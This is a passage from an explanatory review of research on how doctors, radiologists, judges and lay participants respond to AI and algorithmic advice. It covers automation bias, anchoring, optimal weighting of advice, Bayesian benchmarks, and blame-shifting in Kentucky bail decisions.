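Some of the 38 negative consultations might have happened without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and one who says 28% today may well say 23% two weeks later. If the true figure is above 25% and the AI's is below it, that change counts as a negative consultation.

Suppose experts start on the right side of the line in 100 cases where the AI is wrong, and end up on the wrong side in 25 of them. If they would have switched in 15 of those cases on a second look without AI, the AI accounts for only 10 of the switches. Rosbach and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the images twice without AI, so the number of switches caused by the AI is unknown. It is also unknown how many of the 29 positive consultations were due to the AI.

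The regression weights can also overstate the AI's influence. If the expert and the AI make equally large and unrelated errors, and the expert makes a fresh error at each reading, the best prediction of the expert's second reading is about halfway between the first reading and the AI's estimate. This is because the average of two noisy measurements tends to be closer to the truth than either one. A regression would therefore give the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.5 even if the expert never saw it.

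Real experts probably repeat many of their errors, which would lower the AI's weight in such a test. The 0.44 therefore probably reflects some influence from the AI, but it is hard to know how much. Noise could also explain part of the increase under time pressure, since the experts' unaided estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. The fall in average error is better evidence that the AI affected them, because experienced pathologists are unlikely to improve much just by seeing 20 images again.

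The lung trial suggests how common changes unrelated to wrong advice can be. The pathologists were right without the model and wrong with it in 32 cases, but only 12 of these followed a wrong prediction. In at least 19 of the other 20, the model's prediction was right, so it can hardly have misled them.

CORA's users gave their second answer straight after the first, so random changes were less likely. When CORA agreed with a right answer, they changed it to a wrong one in only 6 of 473 cases, or 1.3%. They would probably have changed their answers more often without advice, because agreement discourages second thoughts. The questions that CORA got wrong may also have been harder. Even so, random changes would have to be far more common than 1.3% to explain most of the 35%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate CORA's effect from the effect of reconsidering.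 Separating the two would require a group of doctors who reconsider their answers without advice.

### The Qazi trial

Researchers can avoid the problem of second looks by randomly assigning people different advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues did this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically.

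Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference material. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, and gave the other half the recommendations without these errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The difference was 11.6 points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 points after (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed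 advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw difference on the flawed cases was about 23 points.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specified in advance that a larger difference in scores would indicate stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu disputed this interpretation in *NEJM AI*, which published the trial in 2026. They argued that the trial shows the effect of bad information.

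The control group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the difference between the groups combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The trial's results don't show how much each contributed. If the doctors would have scored 80% on their own, good advice raised scores by about 5 points and flawed advice lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73% on their own, the flawed advice did no harm overall, and the whole difference came from the benefit of good advice.

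Any harm the flawed advice did was automation bias only if the doctors overlooked facts in the case that should have made them doubt the advice. If a laboratory mixed up two blood samples, doctors who read the results would make worse diagnoses, but that would not mean they trusted laboratories too much. The doctors who received ChatGPT's advice also had the case descriptions and were free to ignore the advice, so some of them may well have been too trusting. But one cannot tell from the scores alone how many were.

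The objection therefore seems right about the 14-point difference, which measures how much worse doctors do with flawed advice than with good advice. The difference is still useful to know, because one might have expected the doctors' training to protect them from flawed advice. Qazi and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly. They later ran a trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, and its abstract describes the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

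Studies that compare wrong advice with no advice find harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy below its unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in another study, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

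### Thresholds for saying yes

Advice can also change how much evidence people want before they say yes, without changing how well they tell one kind of case from another. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

Take a doctor who decides whether scans show a tumour. The hit rate, H, is the share of scans with a tumour that the doctor flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of scans without a tumour that the doctor flags. The doctor's sensitivity, d′, and threshold, c, are then:

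d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the doctor flags both kinds of scan equally often, and a higher d′ means the doctor is better at telling them apart. A positive c means the doctor is reluctant to flag scans, and a negative c means the doctor is inclined to flag them.

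Suppose two doctors each read 100 scans with tumours and 100 without. One flags 84 of the tumours and 50 of the healthy scans. The other flags 50 of the tumours and 16 of the healthy scans. Both are right 134 times out of 200, and both have a d′ of about 1. But the first doctor has a threshold of −0.5 and misses 16 tumours, while the second has a threshold of 0.5 and misses 50.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested whether AI recommendations shift people's thresholds in this way. Its 290 UK-based participants judged whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words. The sets contained misleading words, and each person judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

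One group had no AI support. Three groups saw recommendations that GPT-4 had generated in advance, which were right 70% of the time. The first of these saw only the recommendations, the second also saw an explanation, and the third could also explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendations.

Thresholds differed significantly between the groups, but accuracy and d′ did not. The threshold was 1.16 at baseline, without AI. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower when people could also explore alternatives, and 0.34 lower when they also saw an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

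Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because comparing accuracy would not reveal it. It is unclear whether the shift was harmful. A threshold of 1.16 is very cautious, and even the group with explanations remained well above the neutral value of 0. For someone with a d′ of 1, moving from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from about 5% to 9%. The extra hits might justify the extra false alarms in cancer screening, but not in a search for criminal suspects.

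Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because task knowledge improved participants' d′ but had no detectable effect on their thresholds. However, the participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to pathologists or judges.

The same formulas can describe how people respond to advice, if a hit means adopting right advice and a false alarm means adopting wrong advice. CORA's users had a d′ of 0.74 and a threshold of almost exactly 0. They had also rated whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer, and this made a large difference:

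| Doctor's view of the sources | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% | 65% | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None supports the answer | 34% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Doctors who thought a source supported CORA's answer were much more likely to switch, and seemed worse at telling good advice from bad. But the estimates for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

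## When following advice is not a bias

A doctor who adopts an AI system's wrong answer has still made a sensible decision if the system is usually right and the doctor had no reason to doubt it in that case. To call a shift towards advice a bias, researchers need a benchmark for how far the person should have shifted, given what that person knew at the time.

### The best weight on advice

Suppose a manager and an AI system each estimate what a company is worth, in millions of dollars. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. The standard deviation is *h* for the manager's errors and *a* for the AI's. The correlation between their errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

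If the manager gives the AI's estimate a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the manager's error plus w times the AI's. The variance of the final error, which is its standard deviation squared, is then:

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

The best weight makes this as small as possible. At the minimum, the slope with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)h² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)rha = 0

Solving for w gives:

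best weight = (h² − rha) ÷ (h² + a² − 2rha)

The table shows this calculation for a manager whose own errors have a standard deviation of 20. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the final error.

| AI's error (a) | Correlation (r) | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 22.4 |

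A manager who moves halfway to the advice has moved too little in the first two cases and too far in the third, where the resulting error of 22.4 is worse than the error of 20 from ignoring the AI. The weight of advice is 0.5 in all three cases, so it is not enough on its own to tell whether someone is biased.

In the second row, the best weight is 1 even though the manager has an opinion too. With these numbers, the manager's error is the AI's error plus some unrelated noise, so the manager's estimate adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight is 1.33, so the manager should go past the AI's figure. This is because a manager's estimate above the AI's suggests that both are too high. Researchers who clip weights above 1 therefore sometimes discard good judgement, though probably not often.

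If the advice and the person's own estimate are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, as long as their errors are not perfectly correlated. The idea that a rational person compromises halfway comes from this case and applies only to it. The average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found would be ideal if the errors were uncorrelated and the advice had errors about 25% larger than people's own. The pooled data cannot show whether these conditions held.

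### When the advice repeats what you know

A person and an AI make correlated errors when they use the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of advice to a particular person as the best result possible with both sources of information, minus the best result possible with the person's information alone. An accurate AI can have very little value by this measure if it mostly repeats what the person knows.

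If the correlation in the third row of the table rises from 0 to 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate falls from 0.2 to 0. The estimate would still be useful to someone who knew nothing about the company, but the manager should ignore it. A manager who overlooks the correlation and keeps the weight at 0.2 has an error of 21.2, compared with 20 without advice, so even this low weight is too much.

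Amin and colleagues model people who make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. When overlap is low, these people still benefit from the advice. When overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and they benefit only once the AI is accurate enough. When overlap is high, advice is never the best option, and it is best for the person to decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. These results follow from the model's assumptions and don't establish how often real decisions fit each case.

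### Over-reliance on yes-or-no advice

Many researchers say that people rely on AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, even though much of their loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

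Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found in their meta-analysis that human-AI combinations usually did worse than the better of the two alone, though Collins notes that combinations more often came out ahead in creative tasks.

Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance amounts to the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. The appropriate level is how often a rational person with the same information would go with the AI, without knowing in advance which recommendations are wrong. A person over-relies on the AI when above that level and under-relies when below it.

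They then split the loss in two. Say a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right each time. On the 60 sharp scans the AI is right 54 times, and on the 40 blurry ones it is right 8 times. Always following the AI gives 62 correct answers. Following it on the sharp scans and overruling it on the blurry ones gives 54 + 32 = 86, so a doctor who can see which scans are blurry could gain 24 correct answers.

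Now suppose the doctor follows the AI on 50 of the sharp scans and 30 of the blurry ones, and gets 60 right in all. The appropriate reliance level is 60%, and the doctor's is 80%. Someone who followed the AI 80 times but chose the best 80 would get 74 right. The drop from 86 to 74 is the reliance loss, the cost of following the AI too often. The drop from 74 to 60 is the discrimination loss, the cost of following it on the wrong scans. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the 24 available, which gives 0.50 and 0.58.)

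This doctor over-relies on the AI and still does worse than the AI alone, so both can be true at once. Telling the doctor to trust the AI less would address only the reliance loss, and might not help at all if the doctor then overruled it on sharp scans. Under the conventional definition, a perfectly rational doctor would also be at fault for following the AI on six sharp scans where it is wrong and overruling it on eight blurry ones where it is right.

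### Is it a bias to believe the experimenter?

The lack of an agreed benchmark has led to a dispute over two experiments. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define anchoring as giving an AI's prediction more weight than Bayes' rule would, but they measured it by how often people agreed with the AI.

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched that figure. On the 36 test questions, only 58% of the AI's predictions were right, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each question. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25, and the researchers concluded that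 extra time reduces anchoring.

The second experiment had 479 participants, who again heard that the AI was 85% accurate. It was right about 60% of the time, and it lacked three facts about each student that the participants could see. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people without the AI got 62% of the questions right, while people who had its prediction and the same 25 seconds got 37.5% right. Rastogi and colleagues attributed the difference to anchoring.

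Collins objects that these people were using the information they had. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and the training examples were consistent with that. They could have avoided losing accuracy when the AI was wrong only by ignoring it altogether, which would have been unreasonable.

People in the second experiment were right about 62% of the time on their own, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. If that were true and the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs, the AI would be right in about 78% of their disagreements. Anyone who believed the researchers should therefore have deferred to the AI unless they felt unusually sure. The AI was actually 60% accurate, which participants had no way of knowing. At that accuracy, it would be right in about 48% of disagreements, so deferring would be no better than a coin toss.

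Collins also points out that if "anchoring" hurts people when the AI is wrong, it must help them when the AI is right. Both effects occurred, and they roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group with AI advice, and 61.9% in the group without it.

A defender of the experiments could point out, as Rastogi and colleagues do, that AI systems often do worse in use than in testing because the people or cases they are used on have changed. A hospital may tell its doctors that a tool is 85% accurate when it is only 60% accurate on the hospital's own patients, and it is useful to know that the doctors will make mistakes by following it. But this is a reason to study misplaced trust, which the hospital can correct by giving the doctors the right figure, and it doesn't show that they reasoned badly from the wrong one.

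The effect of time is better evidence of anchoring. Participants rejected more of the reversed predictions when they had longer to decide. Belief in the claim about the AI's accuracy cannot explain this, because participants heard the same claim whatever their time limit, and the order of the time limits was random. The result fits the idea that people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it.

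This finding also fits the formula for the best weight. A person with only 10 seconds to read a student's file will make larger errors alone, and when h rises, the best weight on the advice usually rises too, so a rational person in a hurry would defer more. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know how accurate people were without the AI at each time limit, but the only group without it always had 25 seconds. The effect is also uncertain. The estimated rise in disagreement was 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, and Collins notes that the analysis was not pre-registered.

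In another result that favours Collins, people relied on the AI less when they had good reason to. When Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds for the AI's low-confidence predictions and also told them its confidence was low, their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong rose from 37.5% to 43.8%.

So the experiments show that people defer to an AI they believe is accurate, but not that they defer more than they should. Critics of the Qazi trial made a similar complaint about its flawed ChatGPT advice. Collins also suspects that people would have given the AI too little weight if it really had been 85% accurate. Testing that requires advice that is as accurate as claimed and people who have good reason to know it is.

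### Radiologists who moved too little and in the wrong direction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, come close to this with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists used a chest X-ray to estimate the probability that a patient had various conditions. The experiment varied whether they also saw an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They had read about the AI's performance and seen 50 examples of its predictions, and they knew that it used only the X-ray.

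The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the average opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

The average combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, and hurt when they were uncertain. They also hurt when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. A Bayesian with correct beliefs would not do worse on average in any of these groups, because they would give uninformative advice no weight.

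To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. Some radiologists read the same patient in separate sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget the earlier reading. Others gave an estimate without the AI and then a second one with it. The comparison uses odds:

log odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds without AI

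The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. For a Bayesian, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen.

In the model that fitted best, the weight on the AI's evidence (b) was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologist's own assessment (d) was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid in the lungs, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is four times as common when fluid is present as when it is absent. If this evidence is new to the radiologist, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect.

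The same model implies that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction is based on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 20%, so going to 30% is an overreaction even with a weight of 0.26.

Ignoring the overlap can even lead people to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist looks at a suspicious X-ray and estimates a 50% chance of it, and the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, it looks like evidence for the condition, and the radiologist raises the estimate. But if the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays as suspicious as this one, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

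Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, a person who ignored the overlap would adjust their estimate in the opposite direction to a Bayesian. In those cases, the AI's predictions increased the radiologists' average error by about 4 percentage points, whereas a Bayesian's error would have fallen by 8.5 points.

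The benchmark depends on assumptions. Nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist reported without the AI. The size of the underweighting also depends on the model, although b was well below 1 in every version. It was 0.53 in a version where radiologists took full account of the overlap, but that version fitted much worse. The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, and 48% became more accurate with it.

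These results make it hard to interpret changes in agreement in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI system to detect pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. As the paper acknowledges, the fall could mean that the radiologists learned when the AI was right or that they stopped checking it.

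### When nobody knows how accurate the advice is

The AI in the radiology experiment gave a probability. Many systems give only a verdict, such as "high risk", and people often have little idea how reliable it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to advice of this kind. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's recommendations.)

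In the experiment, 377 people in the United States each viewed 160 photographs of faces. For every face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice. The AI was correct about 76% of the time. Participants were correct 62% of the time before seeing its advice and 66% after.

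In 79% of the pairs, the belief did not change. When people were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their estimates moved by less than 1 percentage point on average. Estimates moved much more when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Among people who had given a probability of 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI said "More likely Over 21". When an estimate was just on the other side of 50% from the AI's answer, it moved by only about 8 points.

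Half the participants were told that the AI recommended "Over 21" for about 83% of people who were over 21, and "Under 21" for about 70% of those who were under. An "Over 21" recommendation was therefore about 2.75 times as common for people over 21 as for people under 21. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's, Bayes' rule raises a 2.5% belief that someone is over 21 to about 7%, far less than the 31.8% participants reported. It raises a 45% belief to about 69%, an increase of 24 points, whereas participants moved about 8. By this benchmark, the same people overreacted when they were nearly certain and underreacted when they were unsure.

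Participants who knew the AI's accuracy revised their beliefs in much the same way as those who didn't. Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule fitted the averages well. A person whose belief is below 68% moves about two-fifths of the way to 68% on hearing "More likely Over 21", and a person already above 68% does not move. For "More likely Under 21", the corresponding point is 41%. This rule captured 95% of the predictable variation in beliefs after the advice, compared with 42% for a distorted version of Bayes' rule like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, although the distorted rule was a better fit for about a third of participants.

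Kovach and colleagues explain that no single Bayesian answer exists here, so these apparent departures from Bayes' rule are not necessarily irrational. Applying the rule requires knowing how often the AI recommends "Over 21" for people who are over 21 and for people who are under, among faces that look like this one to this participant. Someone who has no information about the AI can assume any rates, and some choice of rates will justify any increase in their estimated probability that the person is over 21. Going from 45% to 53% is consistent with Bayes' rule if the participant thinks the recommendation is about 1.4 times as common for people over 21 as for people under 21. Going from 2.5% to 31.8% is also consistent if they think the ratio is about 18 among faces that look that young.

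Publishing the AI's average accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because the average may not hold for a particular face. An AI that is right 76% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time about the faces that fool people. A large change of mind would then be sensible. The 7% figure above assumes that the AI isn't more accurate on those faces.

Bayes' rule firmly predicts only that a person who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100% should never change it, whatever the AI recommends. People in the experiment often changed such answers. This is weaker evidence that they broke the rule than it seems, because someone who drags a slider to 0 may only mean "very unlikely".

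Participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first answers gave it less. Someone who gives good advice too little weight may therefore judge the AI's accuracy correctly but overestimate their own ability.

### Designs that can isolate anchoring

The most direct way to detect anchoring is to show people a random or openly worthless number, as in the wheel-of-fortune and loaded-dice experiments. The best weight to give such a number is 0, but we can infer little from the size of the effect about a risk score that people have reason to trust.

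Researchers can also vary the order, showing one group the AI's estimate before the file and another group the file first. Both groups end up with the same information, so a Bayesian would give the same answer either way. A difference between the groups shows that the order had an effect, but not which group came closer to giving the advice its ideal weight. It is better not to ask for a first estimate, since people may anchor on that instead. Agarwal and colleagues, who needed estimates from before and after the advice, checked for order effects and found none on the quality of diagnoses.

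To measure anchoring on useful advice, researchers need to control how accurate the advice is and tell participants its true accuracy. They can create the advice by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each correct answer. Random noise is unrelated to the participants' own errors, so r is 0. Researchers can estimate the size of those errors from a separate group that answers without advice. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, so an average weight of 0.9 would be too high and 0.5 would be too low.

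A second group can receive advice with noise of 40, for which the best weight is 0.2. If people give both kinds of advice a weight of 0.5, they are not responding to its accuracy. An experiment with only the first kind would have shown them trusting the machine too little, and one with only the second would have shown them trusting it too much.

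## How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

Judges and doctors want to make good decisions, but they also want to avoid blame. A recommendation can change how much blame a mistake brings, so they may follow it even if they don't believe it, without making any error of reasoning.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant released without bail will miss court or be arrested again. The judge would lose 10 points of reputation in the resulting scandal, so the expected loss from release is 2 points. If the judge sets money bail, there is a 50% chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 2 points. The expected loss from money bail is therefore 1 point, and the judge chooses it. Now suppose a recommendation to release would let the judge share the blame and lose only 4 points in a scandal. The expected loss from release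 falls to 0.8 points, and the judge releases the defendant without bail, while still believing that the risk is 20%.

The example follows the model in Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, which assumes judges care only about their reputations. In the model, a judge who sets money bail loses no reputation if the defendant offends anyway, because the public thinks the judge was right to be strict. Nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. McKay notes in *Who decides?* (2025) that lenders are in a similar position, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

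### How mock jurors assign blame

The best direct evidence that advice shifts blame comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Jurors could judge the radiologist more harshly for missing something that an AI had caught than for missing it with no AI involved. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI than for disagreeing with it. Telling them the AI's error rate reduced the perceived liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues,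 2026) likewise describes American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

Some of this extra blame may be fair, because when an AI correctly flags a bleed, jurors learn that it was possible to spot. They also seem to care how carefully the radiologist checked. In an experiment reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found fault with a radiologist who missed a flagged bleed after looking at the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice.

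### The Kentucky policy

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky introduced them at different times. Its pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. They then phoned a judge, who could ask for the risk level: low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge heard the level but not the score.

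In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match their existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

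Judges could already get the risk levels before the new law, so if recommendations only provide information, the law should not have changed bail decisions. If recommendations also reduce the consequences judges face for lenient mistakes, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones. Albright tested this on about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she excluded those offences to keep the types of cases comparable.

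### Two ways to estimate the effect

Albright first used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose the rate of lenient bail rose by 18 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants and by 2 points for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The method assumes that without the policy, other causes such as crowded jails would have raised the rate by the same 2 points in both groups, so the estimated effect of the policy is 16 points.

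The estimated increase was 15 to 16 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, or about half. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, although Albright had less than three months of data from that period because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula in March.

Her second method, difference-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but after June 2011 only those with 13 got a recommendation of lenient bail. Judges granted lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cutoff than just above it.

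Defendants on either side of the line also differed in two other ways. Judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 12.7 leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

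### Had judges been using the scores?

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels. For any judge who had ignored them before, the risk level and the recommendation were both new in June 2011, and both methods would attribute their combined effect to the recommendation.

To correct for this, Albright estimated how often judges had used the levels before the law. She looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Being labelled "low" instead of "moderate" raised the chance of lenient bail by 9.9 percentage points after the law and 7.9 before it. If judges considered the levels in every case after the law, and responded to them as they had before, they considered them in about 80% (7.9 ÷ 9.9) of the earlier cases.

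She then applied this figure to the line between moderate and high risk. Judges used the labels only 80% of the time, so the label's full effect could be as large as 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points, instead of the earlier gap of 6.5. Subtracting the missing fifth, 1.6 points, from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40%.

This range does not include statistical uncertainty, and the 80% is an estimate from a short period. If judges actually used the levels in only half of the earlier cases, the bottom of the range would be about zero.

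In her other check, which does not depend on the 80% figure, Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had a score of 0, meaning no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. A judge could see that these defendants were low risk without hearing the label, so the label should have had little effect. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to judges learning about risk.

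### Why did the judges change?

The test on obviously low-risk defendants shows that the recommendation probably did more than inform judges about risk, but it doesn't show that they were worried about blame. Albright's evidence that they were is anecdotal. For example, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Judges in New York often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, but a binding law protects a judge from blame more than advice does.

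Anchoring could also explain the result. A recommendation of no money bail puts $0 in the judge's mind, and thinking about release may bring to mind reasons for it. This could happen even when the defendant is obviously low risk. Benk and Miller found that AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required in word puzzles, where wrong answers had no electoral consequences. Errors in sentencing worksheets also affect sentences, which is further evidence that recommendations matter but doesn't explain why.

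Some judges may have felt obliged to do what the legislature wanted. Others may have disliked having to give a reason for refusing, although a two-word reason takes little effort. A general message to be lenient is a weaker explanation, because judges granted lenient bail to high-risk defendants about as often as before.

A researcher could separate the effect of blame from anchoring by varying who learns about a mistake. If blame matters, the recommendation should have a larger effect on judges who are about to face an election, or in cases that newspapers are likely to cover, whereas anchoring should not depend on either.

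### When departing from advice is costly

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decisions in which people face an extra penalty for mistakes they make against a recommendation. In the bail version, a judge chooses between release, which is risky, and detention, which is safe. Let M be the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court, and D the cost of detaining someone who would have done neither. The judge and the algorithm's designer agree on these costs, but the judge also incurs a penalty, P, if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended detention.

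If the judge puts the risk at p after considering all the evidence, including the recommendation, release has an expected cost of p × (M + P) and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. The judge should therefore release the defendant if:

p ≤ D ÷ (D + M + P)

If D = 1 and M = 3, then without a penalty the judge releases anyone with a risk of up to 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. A penalty of 2 lowers the limit to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%.

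Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention and the judge, having taken that into account, puts the risk at 20%. Releasing 100 such defendants would lead to 20 bad outcomes, at a cost to the public of 60. Detaining them would mean holding 80 people needlessly, at a cost of 80. Release is better for the public, but it would cost the judge 20 × 5 = 100, so the judge detains them all. The judge has understood the evidence correctly, and would have released the same people if the same evidence had come without a recommendation.

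The penalty can also lead judges to ignore information that only they have. For example, a defendant may have explained in court why he missed an earlier hearing. The algorithm has no record of the explanation, and a judge who is afraid to depart from the recommendation won't act on it. If the penalty is large and the algorithm has much less information than the judge, having no recommendation can be better than having one. The penalty makes no difference to a judge who is certain of the outcome, because it applies only to mistakes.

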